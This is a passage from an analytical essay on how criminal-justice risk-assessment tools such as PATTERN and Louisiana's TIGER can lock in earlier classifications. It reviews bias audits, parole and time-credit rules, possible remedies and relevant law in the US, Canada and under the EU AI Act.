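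A simple example shows how a useless tool can pass both an accuracy test and a test for group bias. Suppose that everyone in two groups of 1,000 has a 30% chance of returning to custody after a low classification and a 48% chance after a high one. The difference of 18 points is about the effect that Harding and colleagues estimated for prison compared with probation in Michigan. The tool picks people at random, but it picks more from group A:

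| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Classified high | 600, of whom 288 return (48%) | 400, of whom 192 return (48%) |
| Classified low | 400, of whom 120 return (30%) | 600, of whom 180 return (30%) |
| Everyone | 408 return (41%) | 372 return (37%) |

In this example, people with high classifications return more often, so the tool seems to work. It scores 0.59 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing. Within each classification, the two groups return at identical rates, so a reviewer looking for racial bias would find none. Group A's higher overall return rate would even seem to justify its additional high classifications, although those classifications caused the whole difference between the groups' rates.

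Self-confirmation on this scale could not explain PATTERN's accuracy of about 0.77. The scores in that study also could not have caused the outcomes, because no official had used them. However, the federal security assessment shares many items with PATTERN and may have had some indirect influence on the outcomes.

The earlier lottery design for separating feedback from lasting differences can also reveal self-confirmation. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose randomly giving each person a high or low prediction and testing whether the two groups' outcomes differ. Detecting an effect of 18 points would require only about 110 people per group.

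Their method assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If strict supervision helped half of the people and harmed the other half equally, the average outcome would not change and the test would detect no effect. The larger obstacle is ethical, since a court could hardly justify classifying people as dangerous at random. Randomly deciding whether a judge sees a score, as in the Utah trial, is easier to defend, but it measures only what the score adds to the judge's other information.

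### What the reviews of PATTERN found

Some agencies now test more than overall accuracy. US law requires an annual review of PATTERN, and the National Institute of Justice checks whether changes in score predict reoffending and whether the tool works equally well across racial groups. For the racial test, the institute's consultants compared people with the same score. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often each group reoffended within three years than white people with that score. A minus sign means the tool overpredicted the group's risk relative to white people.

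| | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any reoffending | −6.6 | −4.3 | −9.3 | +12.5 |
| Men, violent | +4.9 | +1.3 | −2.1 (not significant) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Women, any reoffending | −7.9 | −4.4 | −9.9 (not significant) | +11.1 |
| Women, violent | +1.6 | +0.9 (not significant) | −3.3 (not significant) | +2.2 (not significant) |

The general scale overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people and underpredicted it for Native American people. For Black men, the general scale overpredicted reoffending of any kind, while the violence scale underpredicted violence. Most of the differences on the general scale are several times larger than Laufer's one point, and a study found them by measuring people's outcomes only once.

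These errors affect how long people stay in prison, because people classified as medium or high risk cannot earn the extra time credits. Among men who did not reoffend, 41% of Black men were in those categories on the general scale, compared with 19% of white men. The institute points out that such gaps arise partly because the groups reoffend at different rates (50% and 43% here), and that no tool can equalise every measure of error when rates differ. But reoffending here mostly means rearrest, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the true overprediction is larger than the table shows.

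The overprediction for Black men and women was worse than in the group released a year earlier, while for Hispanic men it fell from about 6 points to just over 4. The two groups contain different people, so these changes do not show bias building up in anyone's scores. Changes in arrest rates may explain part of them.

Comparing average scores at the start and end of a sentence comes closer to testing Laufer's idea. On the men's general scale, the gap between Black and white men narrowed from 13.8 points to 13.0, while the gap between Hispanic and white men widened from 2.7 to 3.9. The gap between Native American and white men grew most, from 11.8 points to 15.8. One likely reason is that 64% of Native American men had completed none of the general programmes that lower the score, compared with 44% of white men. The wider gap is not clear evidence of growing unfairness, because Native American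 men reoffended more often than white men with the same score.

None of this rules out the process Laufer describes, because no official had acted on these scores. The review also does not report whether overprediction grows between a person's first and last assessment, which would be the most relevant comparison.

The same bias was present in the earliest versions of PATTERN, and finding it has not been enough to remove it. The Justice Department has since moved the cut-offs, which reduced the tool's racial impact, and prison officials are trying to collect reconviction data as an alternative to rearrest data. According to GAO, the version introduced in May 2022 was still the latest in January 2026.

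### Simulation as an audit

Laufer recommends simulating repeated decisions before approving a tool, and cites *Fairness Is Not Static*, a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues that uses simulations to study long-term fairness. A simulation can follow imaginary people through twenty assessments in seconds, without randomly classifying real people. It can also show which missing facts matter most. In the examples above, the outcome depends heavily on whether an agency carries old scores forward and how much unbiased evidence each assessment adds.

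Laufer says that the 2020 paper demonstrates through simulation that a tool can pass validity tests and still treat groups unfairly. The paper's simulations are of identical people in an urn, with no groups and no validity test. To support the claim, a simulation would need to apply a real scoring form to two groups, run a standard validation study on the results, and then continue for several more assessments.

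The results would still depend on the updating rule, since different rules produced gaps of 10 to 63 points after 100 updates. An auditor could take part of the rule from published forms and part from studies of how officials respond to scores. The effect of each decision on a person's later conduct is much less certain, so the auditor would have to try a range of values and report how much the gap between groups varied.

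## Fairness to people assessed repeatedly, and rules that limit drift

Whether it is unfair for similar people's risk scores to drift apart depends partly on how officials use the scores. A classification can lead to closer supervision or placement in a stricter prison, and in some systems it also affects the release date.

### Time credits in federal prisons

Under the First Step Act, a 2018 US law, federal prisoners without a disqualifying offence can earn the time credits mentioned earlier, at 10 or 15 days for every 30 days in programmes. According to the National Institute of Justice, the higher rate requires a minimum or low classification on both of PATTERN's scales and no rise over two consecutive assessments. Three years of continuous participation would earn 365 days at the ordinary rate and about 548 at the higher one, a difference of six months.

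The timing of one assessment can also reduce the time credits someone earns. In the earlier PATTERN example, the 33-year-old man's incident report makes him medium risk after two months but low risk again by four. If staff score him at two months and not again for 180 days, he loses five days of credit in each of six 30-day periods, or 30 days in all. If his assessment had been due two months later, he would have lost nothing.

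The credit rule also depends directly on earlier classifications. A man who has stayed at low risk gets the extra days, but on the rule's wording a man who has just moved from minimum to low does not, although both are low risk today. Under the Act, people can normally use credits only while they are minimum or low risk, unless a warden approves an exception, so a man who stays at medium may build up credits that never get him out sooner. Among men released in the year to September 2019, 48% would have been medium or high risk on the general scale at their last assessment.

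### Louisiana's parole rule

Federal prisoners can lower their scores, but a Louisiana parole rule gives people little chance of changing a classification that carries a much larger consequence. Since August 2024, people there can get parole only if the state's risk tool, Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry (TIGER), rates them as low risk.

ProPublica and Verite News investigated the rule in 2025. They reported that most of TIGER's items concern the past, such as the offence, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations, and that TIGER does not count anything people do in prison to rehabilitate themselves. The parole board's rules, published by Justia in September 2024, describe a mix of static and dynamic factors. Both accounts could be right, because an item such as work history can change outside prison but hardly inside it.

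Calvin Alexander's case shows how an old decision can affect a later risk score. Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, officials wrote to tell him that his moderate-risk TIGER score had made him ineligible. TIGER gives heavy weight to parole violations, and decades earlier Alexander had broken his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew.

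Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal history, but his hearing took place in 2021, when the board could still use its own judgment. A board member asked him whether the tool might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Alexander had no chance to make the same case. When ProPublica published its report, Allen had gone nearly four years without violating his parole. Many people with a moderate classification never reoffend, so his success does not prove the score wrong.

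TIGER's developers had intended almost the opposite use. Keith Nordyke, one of them, told ProPublica that the aim was to give the people at highest risk the most counselling, therapy and job training. That would tend to bring scores closer together. The tool has also helped some people get out of prison. LSU, whose researchers helped build it, reported in 2021 that a low score was part of the reason Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years.

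Louisiana's parole statute, *RS 15:574.2*, still required a low-risk score in July 2026, along with three years free of major disciplinary offences, 100 hours of pre-release programmes where available, and a unanimous vote. Good conduct is therefore necessary for parole but cannot make up for a moderate score. None of the 2026 laws summarised in *Advancing Reentry* (2026), by the advocacy group Parole Project, changes the low-risk condition, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

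About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, were classified as moderate or high risk when ProPublica investigated, though not all of them were otherwise eligible for parole. In a second report in January 2026, ProPublica counted 185 paroles in the two years after Governor Jeff Landry took office, down 78% from 858 in the two years before. The risk rule caused only part of this fall. The same law requires unanimous votes and a longer clean record, and Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also reports that the share of prisoners with violent convictions has grown from about 43% in 2012 to more than 55%.

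Some people whose score bars them from parole still leave prison early because state law grants them release for good behaviour, and they serve the rest of their sentence under supervision. According to the board's report, the board now reviews their risk information to decide whether to add conditions to that supervision. The conditions may help some of them, but each one is also another rule they could break, and a revocation for breaking it would count in any later TIGER score.

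### Is the divergence unfair?

The argument that it is unfair has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials should treat like cases alike.
2. These people were alike when officials first assessed them.
3. Chance and the system's own decisions made them different.
4. So the later difference does not justify treating one of them more harshly.

Hardly anyone disputes that officials should treat like cases alike. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 1920 ruling in which the US Supreme Court said that "all persons similarly situated should be treated alike". Researchers on algorithms have a mathematical version called individual fairness:

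difference between two people's outcomes ≤ difference between their situations

Deciding when to compare people is harder. A points sheet gives identical scores to identical files, so it can satisfy this condition at every assessment. But by the tenth assessment, two people who began alike may have quite different files, and the condition then allows different scores. Courts can also count a person's history as part of their situation. In *Dobbert v. Florida* (1977), which Nguyen and colleagues cite, the Supreme Court held that a man on death row was not in the same situation as prisoners whose death sentences the state had commuted, because his trial came later. The unfairness argument therefore needs a stronger principle that compares people over the whole series of assessments.

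Critics can object that these people did not begin alike, because real people differ from the start. A man with ten high classifications cannot use them alone to prove that he began like someone with none, as the example of the two imaginary prisons with identical files showed. The claim that people began alike is safer for groups divided by chance. The Californian men whom officials assigned at random to different security levels were alike on average, and so are defendants whose cases go at random to lenient or strict judges. The argument is therefore more useful as a reason to change the rules than as grounds for one person's appeal.

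People may also object that later offences are a person's own choices, whatever prison he was in and however harsh his sentence. The objection is strong when the score rises because of a new conviction. It is weaker when staff in a strict unit catch a breach that staff elsewhere would have missed, because two prisoners who did the same thing then get different scores. It does not apply when a form adds points for a custody level that officials chose for the prisoner's own protection, as Nevada's form can. Even a real offence can depend partly on the situations a person happens to face, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called circumstantial luck. That may be a reason for some leniency, but few people would say it removes responsibility.

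The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that a difference someone did not bring about cannot justify treating them more harshly. A defender of risk scoring can reject this, because the purpose of risk classification is to prevent harm, and criminal history predicts reoffending whatever caused that history. If a violent prison has made a man more dangerous, the state's share of the blame does not reduce the risk to the people around him. Similarly, a patient who caught an infection through a hospital's mistake still has to quarantine.

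But quarantine ends when the infection does, and nobody thinks it should be harsher than necessary. By analogy, a risk that the state helped to create could justify treatment or supervision, but hardly a harsher prison that may increase the risk further. The defence also works only if the classification predicts something, and the federal policy overrides for sex offences did not. Even a tool that correctly estimates that 40 people in 100 will reoffend cannot identify which 40, so the other 60 face the same consequences.

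The argument is therefore strongest against points for how officials treated someone in the past, when those points add little to prediction, and weakest against points for convictions. Most of the possible remedies can target the first kind of item without removing points for convictions.

### Time limits on old records

A time limit removes an entry from the score after a set period. Nevada has one for misconduct in custody but not for revocations. A ten-year limit would have removed Calvin Alexander's old parole violation from his score, although the rest of his record might still have kept him at moderate risk.

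Limiting how many past results count narrows the differences between people's risk levels only modestly, but people no longer stay in the same order. Suppose the basic urn keeps its two original balls but adds balls only for a person's last three results. Risk levels of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% are then equally common, and the standard deviation between people is 0.22, compared with 0.29 in the long run without a limit. The correlation between results ten assessments apart falls much more, from 0.33 to 0.05, because each result affects later ones for less time.

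The loss of accuracy depends on the length of the limit. Dropping a record after seven offence-free years in the community should lose little useful information, since the original federal risk groups differed little by then. A shorter limit would probably lose more, as would one that counted years in prison, where people have fewer opportunities to offend.

Points can also fade gradually. PATTERN sorts a history of serious violence into four bands, from less than 5 years ago to more than 15. This avoids a large change in someone's score on a single anniversary. PATTERN predicts reasonably well with these bands, but we can't tell from that how much the fading raises or lowers its accuracy.

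### Scoring without the earlier classification

An agency can leave the earlier classification off the form or hide it from the scorer. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "fairness through unawareness" for excluding an item from a model. Leaving out custody level would stop a parole board from counting the same conduct twice.

Evidence from PATTERN suggests this would usually reduce accuracy only slightly, because the first score added little to predictions based on the last one. A custody level might add more, but a form could keep most of that information by scoring the behaviour that led to it. Removing the item would not undo the classification's indirect effects, such as extra incident reports from being held in a more violent prison.

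Hiding the earlier result from assessors would matter most for tools that rely on judgment, such as Catalonia's RisCanvi. An assessor who knows that a colleague chose "high" last time may interpret ambiguous behaviour the same way. No trial seems to have tested blind reassessment in prisons. Blinding would be difficult where the assessor already knows the prisoner, and an old score can still reach other officials, as it has reached prosecutors in Catalonia.

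### More weight on recent conduct

Spain already uses a separate form for later assessments in its VioGén system, which helps police protect women who have reported violence by a partner or former partner. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (González-Prieto, Brú and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system works. When a woman first reports violence, an officer completes a form about the incident, the aggressor and any aggravating circumstances. The system adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". Police then choose protective measures.

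If there is another attack, officers complete a follow-up form that gives less weight to the aggressor's earlier police record and adds items on how his aggressiveness is developing. Police also use the form to record the woman's regular reports while the case is open, so new information can change the assessment without a new offence. The system had about 64,000 active cases at the end of 2020, so such a form is practical on a national scale.

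The follow-up form's effect on accuracy is less clear. González-Prieto and colleagues tested machine-learning alternatives to the first form's risk rating, but did not compare the follow-up form with one that kept the old weights. They also explain that any evaluation is difficult because, when no attack follows a high rating, the protection may have worked or the rating may have been wrong, and police cannot leave a comparison group of women unprotected to find out. The balance of harms differs from that in parole because a rating that falls too quickly puts the woman in danger.

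In a prison, the benefit of giving recent conduct more weight depends on whether that conduct is independent of the last classification. In the earlier model with a constant decision weight of 0.1, doubling the share of fresh evidence from 10% to 20% reduces the standard deviation between people from 0.11 to 0.08. But if recent misconduct partly reflects how closely staff were watching, giving it more weight also increases the decision weight. If both double, the standard deviation rises to 0.16. Half of the effect of an unlucky result would still disappear after about three assessments instead of seven, so differences between people would be larger but would not last as long.

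The remedy therefore works best for conduct that staff observe in much the same way everywhere, such as completing courses. For misconduct, an agency could compare people only with others in the same kind of unit.

### The lowest score from equally good models

When equally accurate models disagree about a person, an agency can use the lowest score, as Singh and Castillo did in the Catalan test described earlier. For the 1,881 people in that test, their error rates imply approximately the following numbers:

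| | Wrongly expected to return to prison | Returned but missed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 70 | 460 | 71.5% |
| One new model | 570 | 90 | 64.6% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 370 | 170 | 71.2% |

The lowest-score rule wrongly predicts a return to prison for about 200 fewer people than one new model does, but it misses about 80 more people who do return. Whether this is better depends on how serious the new offences are and what happens to people with high scores. RisCanvi is correct about as often overall, but only because it predicts that nearly everyone will stay out of prison.

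Singh and Castillo also tried combining the models, choosing one at random for each person, and using the highest score. Using the lowest score worked best when they weighted accuracy equally for people who returned to prison and people who did not. They suggest this is because most people do not return, and because the training data left out recently released people who had not yet returned. A model that did not already overpredict might gain less from using the lowest score.

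They argue that, legally, the rule acts as a "built-in appeal". Prisoners usually cannot see how a model works, so they cannot show that an equally good one would have given them a lower score. Under the rule, they get the lower score automatically. This would remove some of the bad luck that starts people on a path to higher scores, mainly near the cut-off. It would not help someone whom every model scores high because of an earlier decision on their record.

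The agency would need to fix the pool of models in advance, because adding a model can only lower a person's score or leave it unchanged. Otherwise, someone who wanted lower scores could keep adding models.

### Correction and appeal

The right to correct a mistake helps most when it is used soon after the mistake. In the basic urn, a mistaken high classification at the first assessment raises a person's expected risk level by 1/3 compared with a low one. If officials correct it immediately, the whole effect disappears. If they change only that entry after ten assessments, the level falls by 1/12, which is a quarter of the effect. The other three-quarters comes from later high classifications that the mistake made more likely. To correct the mistake effectively, staff would therefore also need to review the decisions and scores that followed.

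Correcting factual errors should improve accuracy, and it mainly takes staff time. Singh and Castillo cite reporting by Rebecca Wexler on cases where record-keeping mistakes contributed to parole denials for people who had made substantial progress in prison. But there seems to be no research on how often prisoners succeed in correcting a risk score, or how much this changes their later scores.

People cannot challenge points they do not know about. Alexander, who cannot read or write, told ProPublica through a fellow prisoner that people in prison had no idea how TIGER's scores work. Nguyen and colleagues report that private companies supply most of the tools US state governments use. In a 2021 case about COMPAS in New York, an expert could examine the tool only under strict confidentiality terms.

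An appeal helps only if there is an error to correct. A man who happened to have his PATTERN assessment two months after an incident, instead of four, has an accurate file, so only a rule that lets him ask for an early reassessment would help him.

### Fresh assessments on a schedule

A fresh assessment recalculates the score from current facts instead of adjusting the last total. New facts prevent lock-in, so regular reassessment helps only if there is something new to score. Reassessing someone on TIGER every month would achieve little if none of its items can change in prison. It could even do harm where old classifications influence new ones, because each extra assessment adds another result that can influence later ones.

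With enough time between assessments, accuracy is likely to improve, as it did between PATTERN's first and last scores, but a few months may be too short.

Agencies often miss their own assessment deadlines, including in Catalonia and in US federal prisons, and the delay disadvantages people who have improved. A federal prisoner whose score has fallen from medium to low keeps earning credits at the lower rate until staff record the change, losing five days of credit for every 30 days of delay. A simple safeguard would be to backdate the better rate to the day the assessment was due.

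Long waits between decisions can cancel out the benefit of frequent scores. In Louisiana, a person denied parole may now have to wait five years to reapply, instead of two.

### The law in the United States and Canada

US law gives people little direct protection against drift. Nguyen and colleagues found that statutes and regulations on risk tools often control which items a tool may use or how it treats different groups, but rarely require it to give similar individuals similar results.

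In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known US ruling on risk scores, Eric Loomis challenged his six-year sentence because the judge had considered a COMPAS score and the tool's maker kept its method secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings about the tool's limits. The court did not consider what happens when one score influences another, and its ruling binds only Wisconsin courts.

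Louisiana's rule gives a score the kind of decisive role that *Loomis* forbids at sentencing. But parole is legally different, because the US Constitution does not guarantee it. Retroactivity is a more promising ground for a challenge. Legal scholars told ProPublica that the rule may violate the constitutional ban on increasing punishment retroactively, since it applies to people who committed their crimes before the law changed. Under *Garner v. Jones* (2000), a challenger would have to show that the rule creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment.

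Canadian law gives more protection to prisoners who are reassessed. In *May v. Ferndale Institution* (2005), prison officials used a computerised scale to review men serving life sentences in minimum security, then moved them to medium security without alleging new misconduct. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled the transfers unlawful because officials had not disclosed how the scale turned answers into a score. Without that information, the men could not check or dispute the result.

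In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, argued that nobody had shown that several psychological and risk tools used by the federal prison service worked for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to keep the information it uses about prisoners accurate, up to date and complete. The Supreme Court held that this duty covers the results of such tools, and that the service had breached it by using them for years without looking into known concerns. The Court found no breach of Ewert's constitutional rights.

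The duty to keep information up to date could also support a challenge to an old classification that staff never revisited, although *Ewert* did not decide this. Under the same law, prisoners can ask for corrections to their files. If the prison service refuses, it must attach a note describing the requested correction.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that assess a person's risk of reoffending as high-risk when police, prosecutors or prison authorities use them. It bans predictions of crime that rest only on profiling or personality traits. The Act covers AI systems, so it probably doesn't apply to a scoring sheet that staff add up by hand, with points that people chose.

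Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties for these uses would begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2027. A public authority already using a system when the duties begin has until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. RisCanvi has been in use since 2009, so Catalonia might not have to comply before August 2030 if it keeps the present version.

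Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. This duty covers retraining loops, so it is narrower than Singh and Castillo suggest when they write that the Act requires high-risk systems to mitigate feedback loops. It would not apply to a tool with fixed points, which does not continue to learn, even if one high classification leads directly to the next.

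Article 10 comes closer to addressing feedback on one person because it requires developers to examine their training and test data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. A developer could meet this duty by checking whether custody levels or revocations in the data partly reflect earlier scores, though the Act does not specify this check. Articles 17 and 72 also require developers to keep monitoring a system once it is in use.

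Article 86 of the Act will also entitle people to an explanation when an authority relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A prisoner could use it to find out whether an old classification had counted against him, but the Act does not require the authority to remove that classification.
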